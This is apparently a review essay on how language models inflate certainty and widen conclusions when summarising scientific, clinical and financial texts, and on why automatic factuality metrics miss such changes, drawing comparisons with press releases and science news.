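Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic checks to find out what raises and lowers their scores. One used questions, one used entailment, and three were models trained for the purpose. The sixth, ChatGPT-DA, asks a language model (here GPT-4o mini) to rate the summary.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict people's verdicts on summaries from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy to judge if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checks did worse on the hard summaries. A summary that loses only the word "may" would probably be hard, because it is unfaithful but shares almost all its words with the source.

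Ramprasad and Wallace then took summaries with known errors and compared edits that corrected the error with edits that only reworded the text. A good check should raise its score for a correction and leave it unchanged for rewording, but several checks' scores changed at least as much after harmless rewording as after real corrections. Two of the trained models often gave lower scores when an edit added a "not" without changing the meaning, such as replacing "mistakenly believed" with "did not realize". The scores are therefore sensitive to small words but don't reliably reflect how those words affect the meaning.

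Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to the end of a summary also raised the scores from most of the entailment-based and trained checks by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace admit they picked for effect, a similar addition raised the score of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change the result from fail to pass on a test with a threshold of 0.5.

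ChatGPT-DA was the most reliable of the six and was mostly unaffected by such tricks. But it sometimes scored summaries against what the model had learned in training instead of against the source. When the source was an ordinary Wikipedia article, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one 0.2% of the time. When the researchers altered the article to contain a falsehood, and the unsupported summary gave the true fact, the rate rose to 3.1%.

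That is still rare, and newer models may do better, but the same weakness could affect hedges. Suppose an old paper concludes that smoking may cause lung cancer, and a summary drops "may". The summary is now closer to the truth but less faithful to the paper. A judge model that has learned from many texts that smoking causes lung cancer could easily rate the summary as faithful.

The main experiments included no changes to hedges, so they don't measure how often these checks miss one, but they do give good reason not to assume that the checks would catch it. The tests in the previous section showed that language model judges can compare certainty when instructed to. A judge asked only whether a summary is consistent with its source has to decide for itself whether a missing "may" matters.

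The way researchers have classified errors may help explain why so few checks test for changes in certainty. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into those that distort information in the source and those that add to it. FRANK, a benchmark from 2021, used finer categories, such as a wrong person, a wrong action, or a wrong time or place. Neither scheme had a separate category for changes in certainty. Researchers then tested new checks on summaries labelled under these schemes, so detecting lost hedges would have done little to improve a check's results.

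### Why similarity scores miss the change

BERTScore, which Du and colleagues used on their clinical texts, measures how similar two texts are without testing whether one entails the other. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

A qualifier therefore counts for about as much as any other word. Suppose a rewrite of a 100-word passage drops its one "possible" and changes nothing else, so that a possible diagnosis becomes a definite one. If the closest remaining match for "possible" has a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1, the average for the passage falls by only about 0.5 ÷ 100, or half a percentage point.

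This may be why BERTScore stayed around 82% in the clinical test whether or not Du and colleagues told the models to preserve hedges. Yet in Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries, that instruction raised the share of surviving claims that kept their original level of certainty from 46% to 63%, and cut the share that became definite from 38% to 24%.

### What a low hallucination rate leaves open

A low hallucination rate is decent evidence that a model seldom invents facts, but weak evidence that it keeps qualifiers. A model could achieve a rate of 0% by repeating only the source's definite claims. It could also achieve a low rate while changing "may" to "is" throughout, if the detector didn't flag those changes.

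Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate of the models on the FaithJudge poster, at 6.3%. But in the clinical test, without the instruction to preserve hedges, it turned about 1.5 qualified claims per summary into definite ones. The documents contained 7.65 qualified claims on average, and the model kept half of these in its summaries and made 38% of those definite (7.65 × 0.50 × 0.38 ≈ 1.5).

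The comparison is rough because FaithJudge used different texts and Du and colleagues deliberately chose documents with several levels of uncertainty. Misread negations could also have inflated the 38%. But they would not easily explain why an instruction about hedged statements cut the figure to 24%, so a good part of the loss is probably real.

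## How often do models turn "may" into "is"?

According to one scientific paper, the happiness people feel at having a child "may be" strongest the first time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, changed "may be" to "is" when it paraphrased the sentence. Belem and colleagues found that four of the five models they tested made the most tentative scientific findings sound surer at least half the time. For uncertain sentences in X-ray reports, the figure was 25% to 30%. In longer clinical documents, Du and colleagues found that about two in five of the qualified claims that survived a rewrite became definite statements. These rates are all for a single rewrite, and they vary widely with the text, the task and the way researchers count.

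### Single sentences

The table gives the results for single scientific findings and single sentences from chest X-ray reports. The percentages include changes in either direction. Each ratio is inflation divided by deflation, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Ratio, science | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified | Ratio, X-ray |
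|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

Even in the simplest task, paraphrasing one scientific finding in one sentence, models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings. The X-ray rates are much lower. The lowest, GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% for simplified X-ray sentences, may reflect no real changes, because an earlier version of the judge reported changes at about the same rate in pairs of scientific sentences that were meant to be equally certain.

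Rates were highest in the news task, which asked each model to imagine it was a *New York Times* journalist. One source sentence said "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the quoted words with "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama wrote much the same. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that". It usually stayed close to the researchers' verbs, so it had fewer chances to change how sure they sounded.

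Journalists drop hedges too, so the models might only be imitating news writing. To check this, Belem and colleagues gave the same judge news sentences that people had written about these findings. The judge flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, about half the rate of the lowest-scoring model. The researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have had more context and different editorial aims.

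The sample may also understate how often journalists distort certainty. It includes only findings whose news version human raters had judged a close match to the original, which probably excludes some of the loosest reporting. The models' rewrites were not filtered this way. But the rough correction for the judge's errors described earlier lowers the journalists' rate to about 13%, while the models' rates still range from about 38% to 76%. The models probably distort certainty more often than science journalists, but only a test that gives both the same findings and instructions could show by how much.

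### More inflation than deflation

Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. Even when Belem and colleagues excluded smaller differences by counting only the news rewrites in which the judge called one text "clearly" more confident, four of the five models inflated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated it.

Two models in the table are exceptions. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science, but it inflated X-ray sentences three times as often as it deflated them. Llama was balanced on science and deflated X-ray sentences more often than it inflated them.

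Llama's result, however, depends on the judge. When the older trained model scored the texts, Llama inflated scientific findings about 1.8 times as often as it deflated them, and X-ray sentences about six times as often. Most of its deflations may have been slight, because the older model sorts texts into only three levels and could easily miss a shift within one. GPT-5.4 nano's balance on science is better established, because both measures show it.

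These averages mix tentative sentences with confident ones, and only the tentative ones contain a "may" that a model could drop. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the source texts by how certain they sounded and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter. Among the scientific findings, the least certain quarter used wording such as "These results suggest" and "may", while many in the most certain quarter reported a measurement without qualification.

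In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative findings sound more certain. The models made 20% to 50% of the most confident findings sound less certain. With X-ray sentences, they inflated the certainty of 25% to 30% of the uncertain ones and generally deflated it in fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Llama was again the exception in both fields, deflating confident texts at least as often as it inflated tentative ones.

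Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because very tentative and very confident sentences have little room to become more extreme. But the two groups were the same size, so this effect alone should have produced about as much deflation as inflation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the findings that already sounded most confident. In one, the researchers wrote "We show" that a single meal had a lasting impact, and Gemini changed "show" to "demonstrate".

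### Larger models

The five models in the first table are mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the same companies on two tasks, to see whether more capable models do better. In this table, the last column for each task is the total minus the inflation.

| Model | News: any change | Surer | Less sure | X-ray paraphrase: any change | Surer | Less sure |
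|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
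| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

On the news task, the Claude models improved steadily with size, and nearly all of the improvement came from less inflation. The GPT family's total distortion rate barely changed, from 44.3% for the smallest model to 46.1% for the largest, because deflation rose as inflation fell by about a third. GPT-5.4 added doubt to scientific findings twice as often as it removed it, so its news rewrites are more likely to be needlessly cautious than overstated. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted fewer findings than its smaller relative but inflated just as many.

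Model size made no consistent difference on X-ray sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 changed almost as many as Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 changed more than GPT-5.4 mini.

GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest totals on both tasks, but it was also the judge, and language models tend to favour their own writing. The older scorer also detected less distortion in its rewrites than in GPT-5.4 nano's on these two tasks, though the gap on news was small. The larger Claude and Gemini models are also newer than the small ones, so their results don't separate the effect of size from that of newer training. These tests ran between March and May 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

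### Whole abstracts and X-ray reports

People rarely ask a model to rewrite one sentence, and Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts. They chose 500 academic abstracts from 2020 because people had almost certainly written them without a chatbot's help. The models paraphrased each abstract and separately summarised it in one sentence. They also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports, each with at least one sentence that expressed uncertainty.

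In the abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge found in both versions. Changes towards certainty outnumbered changes towards doubt by a factor of 3 to 11, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. GPT-5.4 nano inflated and deflated single findings about equally often, but it inflated claims in abstracts three times as often as it deflated them. The published rates combine the paraphrases with the one-sentence summaries, so they do not show which task caused most of the inflation.

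In the X-ray reports, the models changed the level of certainty in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Three of the five raised it more than twice as often as they lowered it, while Qwen3 and Llama did each about equally often.

Even when few sentences change, many reports can contain a change. The reports used in the single-sentence test had about six sentences each in their findings sections. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of changing, about 11% of six-sentence findings sections will contain at least one change (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11). At 5% per sentence, about 26% will.

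These results deserve less trust than those for single sentences, because nobody has compared the judge's verdicts on whole documents with independent human ratings. The researchers call the whole-document results initial evidence.

### Clinical documents under plain prompts

The clinical test by Du and colleagues used longer documents, averaging 572 words. The plain prompts for the clinician summaries and patient rewrites did not mention uncertainty, but the patient prompt asked for clear language "without changing its meaning".

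| Model | Task | Claims that survived | Survivors at original level | Survivors made definite | Original level kept, of all source claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinician summary | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clinician summary | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Clinician summary | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient rewrite | 33% | 34% | 45% | 11% |
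| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient rewrite | 47% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Patient rewrite | 48% | 38% | 43% | 18% |

Of the qualified claims that survived, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty and 38% to 45% became definite statements. All three models did worse in patient rewrites than in summaries, and in the rewrites more claims became definite than kept their original level. For every 100 qualified claims in the source, Claude Haiku 4.5's patient rewrites mentioned 33, kept the original certainty of 11 and stated 15 as definite.

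The scoring may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, though. A program searched the output for each medical claim by matching its exact words, a standard variant or a shared code in a medical dictionary. Rewrites for patients replace technical terms with everyday ones, which the program could miss, so it may have counted some claims as missing when they were there in other words.

The same could happen to the hedges. The full list of cues in the paper's appendix includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", although a shorter list in the main text includes "may" on its own. If the program checked the models' output against the full list, it would count "You may have pneumonia" as a definite diagnosis.

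Plain negations complicate all these figures, as they did the earlier ones. They are 35% of the qualified claims in the source, and without separate results for them, nobody can tell exactly how the real hedges fared. Take Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries, and assume that negations make up the same 35% of the surviving claims:

- If the scoring program counted 90% of the negations as kept and 10% as definite, then only about 18% of the other claims kept their level and about 59% became definite.
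- If it misread half of the negations as definite and counted the rest as kept, then about 40% of the other claims kept their level and about 37% became definite.

The published figures overstate how well the models preserve hedges in the first case and are roughly right in the second. In the separate sorting test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95 out of 100 on negations but only 67 on single claims marked "possible". A model that recognises negations more reliably than hedges probably also preserves negations more often, which is some evidence for the first case.

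But Claude Haiku 4.5's patient rewrites suggest that something also went wrong with the negations. Only 34% of the surviving claims kept their level, slightly less than the negations' share of the source. If nearly all the negations had survived and counted as kept, almost no hedges could have kept their level. Either the model left out many negations, the program misread some of them, or almost every hedge was lost, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

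### Video transcripts

Doctors and scientists hedge in fairly standard ways, but people hedge differently when they talk. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* examines summaries that Qwen2 7B, a small, older model, wrote from the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. The researchers counted hedges per word, with separate lists for conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I feel that", and formal ones, such as "it is considered that".

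The summaries had fewer hedges per word than the transcripts. Formal hedges became more common, but not by enough to offset the drop in conversational ones. Some of the speakers' doubt may have been reworded rather than lost, as when "it might" becomes "there is a possibility". Word counts cannot show whether this happened, because they do not track each claim from the transcript into the summary.

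In a separate count using a standard psychological word list, tentative words and words expressing certainty both became less frequent, so the summaries were not simply more assertive. Hedge rates did not change significantly when another system copied the health-related sentences word for word instead of summarising them.

The researchers then asked another language model whether each video was medically sound or misleading. It judged one of the 64 misleading videos sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. It also wrongly flagged fewer of the 10 sound videos with the summaries, two instead of six. The loss of hesitant language may have contributed, but the summaries also had less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms, which could make a dubious video seem authoritative. Because the summaries changed in several ways at once, the test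 cannot show how much the hedges mattered.

### Company reports and research abstracts

Belem and colleagues say certainty distortion still needs testing in law and finance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who include staff at J.P. Morgan Chase and BlackRock, provide related evidence from finance in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They had GPT-5.4 mini summarise 300 quarterly report sections in which managers of large US companies discuss results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. The summaries were about 4% to 5% as long as the originals.

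The researchers split the texts into individual facts and labelled some of them "context", meaning caveats, comparisons and other details that help an investor interpret the headline results. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but 9% of those in the summaries, so a context fact was about a third as likely as the average fact to appear in the summaries (9 ÷ 25 = 0.36). The transcripts of investor calls were shorter, and their summaries kept more of the context.

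Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it pointed to a rising, falling or steady share price. The summary changed the verdict for 31.5% of the quarterly reports. Some of these changes were noise, since the models also changed their verdict on 7% of the reports when they reread the original. For the calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

To test whether missing context caused the changed verdicts, Lee and colleagues added the lost context facts back to the affected summaries of quarterly reports. This restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Lost context therefore explains some of the changed verdicts, but probably not most. The study also doesn't measure expressed certainty, since a summary can keep or drop words like "may" regardless of whether it keeps the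 caveats.

Hedges have also become rarer in the abstracts of machine-learning papers, which is consistent with models removing them. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in these abstracts and found that their rate fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. Over the same period, stock phrases such as "recent advancements in" became far more common, which suggests that many researchers were writing with a model's help. But the count compares different papers from different years, so it doesn't show that a model removed a hedge from any of them. Researchers may also have changed how they write for other reasons.

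### Why the rates differ so much

Belem et al. and Du et al. both tested Claude Haiku 4.5, partly on hospital records from related collections. Their estimates of how often the model makes a text sound more certain range from 3% to 50%.

| Text and task | What the rate covers | Made surer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding, rewritten as news | All sentences | 50% |
| X-ray sentence, paraphrased | All sentences | 20% |
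| X-ray sentence, simplified | All sentences | 12% |
| Abstract, paraphrased or summarised | Claims found in both versions | 21% |
| X-ray findings section, paraphrased or simplified | Sentences matched in both versions | 3% |
| Clinical document, summarised for a clinician | Surviving claims with a cue | 47% |
| Clinical document, rewritten for a patient | Surviving claims with a cue | 49% |

(The last two figures add the claims that moved part of the way towards certainty to those that became definite.)

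Much of the spread comes from which sentences or claims are counted. Uncertain sentences made up half of the single-sentence test, but they are a much smaller share of a full X-ray report. If one sentence in six were uncertain, and a model inflated 27% of those and none of the others, the rate for the whole report would be 4.5%, close to the 3% in the table. The clinical documents are at the other extreme because every claim counted there has an uncertainty cue that could be dropped.

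The rate of distortion also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted far more scientific findings when it wrote them up as news than when it paraphrased them. Similar tasks can also come with different instructions. The prompt for simplifying single X-ray sentences required the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. The plain prompt for rewriting clinical documents required it to keep the meaning but also to sound "calm, and supportive", which could make it less likely to list many possible medical problems.

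How large a change must be to count can affect the rate even more, as the earlier comparison of all changes with clear ones in the news rewrites showed. But a stricter threshold does not always produce a lower rate. Du and colleagues call a claim definite only if it has lost its cue entirely, yet their rates are among the highest, probably because they score only claims that originally had a cue and may miss hedges that a model has reworded.

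The choice of judge can change the result even when the rewrites are identical. GPT-5.4 mini flagged changed certainty in 38% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings, while the older trained scorer flagged it in 25% to 36%. For paraphrased X-ray sentences, the rates were 24% to 38% with GPT-5.4 mini and 6% to 13% with the older scorer. The older scorer is poor at detecting added certainty, so its rates are probably too low, while GPT-5.4 mini's rates include false alarms and very slight changes.

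## Do summaries of research claim more than the research did?

A summary can keep every "may" in a paper and still claim too much, by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about everyone with the disease. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that most of the ten models they tested widened conclusions in this way. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, included a broad conclusion in its summaries of 89 of 100 medical abstracts, although only 20 of the original abstracts had one. Those models are now old, and much of what the study counted was a change of tense. It is unclear whether that misleads readers.

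### Three ways to widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts under several prompts and settings. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900.

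Two researchers marked each text as broad if its conclusions made a generic claim, used the present tense, or gave advice. A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of the category the writer means. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed well with the other two (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). The table gives an example of each change.

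| Change | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about a particular group becomes generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them. (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
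| Description becomes advice | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already have heart disease. | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for such patients. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Llama's sentence about enoxaparin began with "the study suggests", so a check that looked only for hedges would have passed it.

### How often the models did it

These are the six newer models' results on the 100 medical abstracts, after a plain request for a summary. The right-hand column covers only the 80 abstracts that had no broad conclusion of their own.

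| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion (of 100) | Narrow abstracts made broad (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 |

The paper's headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already broad from totals like those in the middle column. It covers three different prompts, and the 73% was for Llama under a prompt that asked for accuracy.

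Claude models widened the fewest conclusions, and the paper reports no significant difference between any of them and the original abstracts. This makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it should, because it doubled the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 40. That is one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralise.

Newer models often did worse than older ones from the same company. The number of broad summaries rose from 51 with Llama 2 to 89 with Llama 3.3, from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7, and from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, though it fell with ChatGPT-4.5. The Llama comparison is more reliable than the others, because the researchers used the older GPT and Claude models through a programming interface and the newer ones through public websites with undisclosed settings.

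Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves on this measure.

Odds are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it, so this does not mean that models wrote five times as many broad summaries. On the medical abstracts, for example, ChatGPT-4o wrote about three times as many broad conclusions as the originals (65 against 20), but its odds were more than seven times as high. The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. Specialists writing for doctors are a demanding standard, and a university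 press office might have done worse.

### Mostly medicine, and mostly tense

Nearly all of the broadening happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the other journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion. Given the plain request, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 broad summaries, so the total barely changed. The newer models summarised only medical texts.

Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, which the coding treats as narrow. The paper breaks down the changes by type for the older models. Under every prompt, the number of their summaries newly scored as broad exactly equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so tense seems to have determined the score. Many of these summaries also dropped a limit on who or what the result covered, but a summary could count as an overgeneralisation for changing "reduced" to "reduces".

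### How people read "is effective"

"The drug was effective in this trial" refers to the patients who took it, while "the drug is effective" doesn't specify for whom, at what dose or for how long. Generic statements like the second are inherently ambiguous. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't, and "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could mean some people, most people or everyone.

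*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers resolve this by showing 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 chats each.

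Across all readers, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and a hedge by 0.30. Differences between readers were about as large. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand.

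Changing a conclusion from the generic ("reduces") to the past tense ("reduced") also lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. A summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" therefore affects a psychologist's reading more than a patient's, because the patient was likely to read the past-tense version broadly anyway. Putting summaries back into the past tense would do little to narrow the general public's reading. Explicit limits such as "over 26 weeks" might do more, but the study did not test them.

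The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, saying that hedging "can dilute the message". This is consistent with its predecessors' summaries, but a model's stated preference is a weak guide to how it writes. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests that", yet an earlier DeepSeek model had widened the claims in 29 of the 80 narrow abstracts.

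### Do newer models still do it?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 test on the models of 2026. The closest is an informal test in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, in which Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The summaries did not reliably overgeneralize in the same ways, but Grawitch acknowledges that one article cannot establish a rate.

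*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers to questions about research papers, while two smaller models made a few. But the study counted omissions separately, which would include a missing qualifier such as "in this sample", and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than any of the others.

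Overstatement is worse when models combine many papers. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it has some support in the evidence but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One agent searches the cited documents for support for each conclusion, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. A language model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. The results below are for the largest of their four question sets.

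| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

One kind of error was to make a claim broader than the evidence supported. One report claimed that models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, "require substantially fewer parameters". The evidence showed only that some image models of this kind needed less computing power for training in particular comparisons, and they were often as large as the models they were compared with, or larger.

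The scores also cover overconfident wording and ignored disagreements between sources, so they are not rates of lost scope qualifiers. They are also rough. When a person rescored a sample, only 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored 3 or above stayed in that range. Even so, the problem clearly persists in models newer than those of early 2025. The earlier ranking of companies did not hold, since OpenAI's systems did better than Anthropic's here.

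Some of this loss happens before the model writes anything. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19%. Luna worked mostly from short search extracts, which may omit limitations stated in the body of a paper.

### Press releases and science news

People exaggerated research findings long before chatbots did. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the papers they described and with 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014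 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Press releases, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News after an exaggerated release, 2011 | News after other releases, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or more direct advice | 40% | 51% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell finding applied to people | 36% | 21% | 86% | 10% |

Based on the 2011 rates and the numbers of stories, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that was already exaggerated. Most of the exaggeration therefore seems to start at the university, before journalists are involved, and scientists usually approve the release. But this is a correlation, and press officers and journalists might be tempted to exaggerate the same papers. In the later sample, exaggerated releases were still linked to exaggerated stories for causal claims and animal research,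 but not for advice.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found caveats in only about 15% of press releases. The odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one, and journalists were no less likely to cover releases with caveats.

Utrecht University's announcement of Peters and Chin-Yee's study is a small example of a summary that claims more than the research did. The announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were inaccurate, and the 73% came from one model under one prompt.

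Papers often claim more than their research supports, and a faithful summary of one that does would repeat the overstatement. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of the papers in their sample claimed a cause on the basis of correlations. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024), Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found that 52.5% of clinical articles generalised beyond the national population that the researchers had sampled. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that 52.5% of AI evaluation abstracts, coincidentally the same share, generalise from a result about particular models to a claim about "AI".

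### What does a summary owe its source?

Grawitch objects that a summary is supposed to generalise. Readers want to know what a finding means and do not expect every limit on where it applies. The abstract is also among the most cautious parts of a paper, and the discussion section routinely claims more. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries depart from a cautious style of writing but did not show which departures are unreasonable. The figures for medicine and tense give this objection some support.

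Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified and that generics can make science easier to follow. They did not try to judge which claims were justified. They hold that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get that text's claims, so any broadening is an error even if the broader claim is true. Sumner and colleagues add a practical reason to use the paper as the baseline. Researchers are under pressure to publish, so a paper probably already contains the strongest conclusion its evidence supports.

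The source is still an imperfect standard for judging a summary. An abstract can contain "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results warrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that spin generally swayed models more than it swayed experts. Bratton and colleagues also point out that advice addressed to doctors may need different wording for patients, and that their own coding could mistake this rewording for exaggeration.

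*CalBrief* (2026), a benchmark for research briefings written by models, does not mark a conclusion as weak just because its scope is narrow, as long as the evidence directly supports it and the wording stays within what the researchers measured. A summary can therefore state a limited claim directly. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, focus mainly on whether a reader can recover the context that a summary removed.

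One of the study's examples shows where each side is right. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

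The present tense is easy to defend here, because researchers run a trial to learn about future patients and doctors need to apply the result to them. The other changes are harder to justify. Leaving out the 26-week duration matters because type 2 diabetes usually lasts far longer. The word "effective" on its own leaves out that the comparison was with a placebo rather than another drug. Nothing in the authors' conclusion corresponds to the word "safe".

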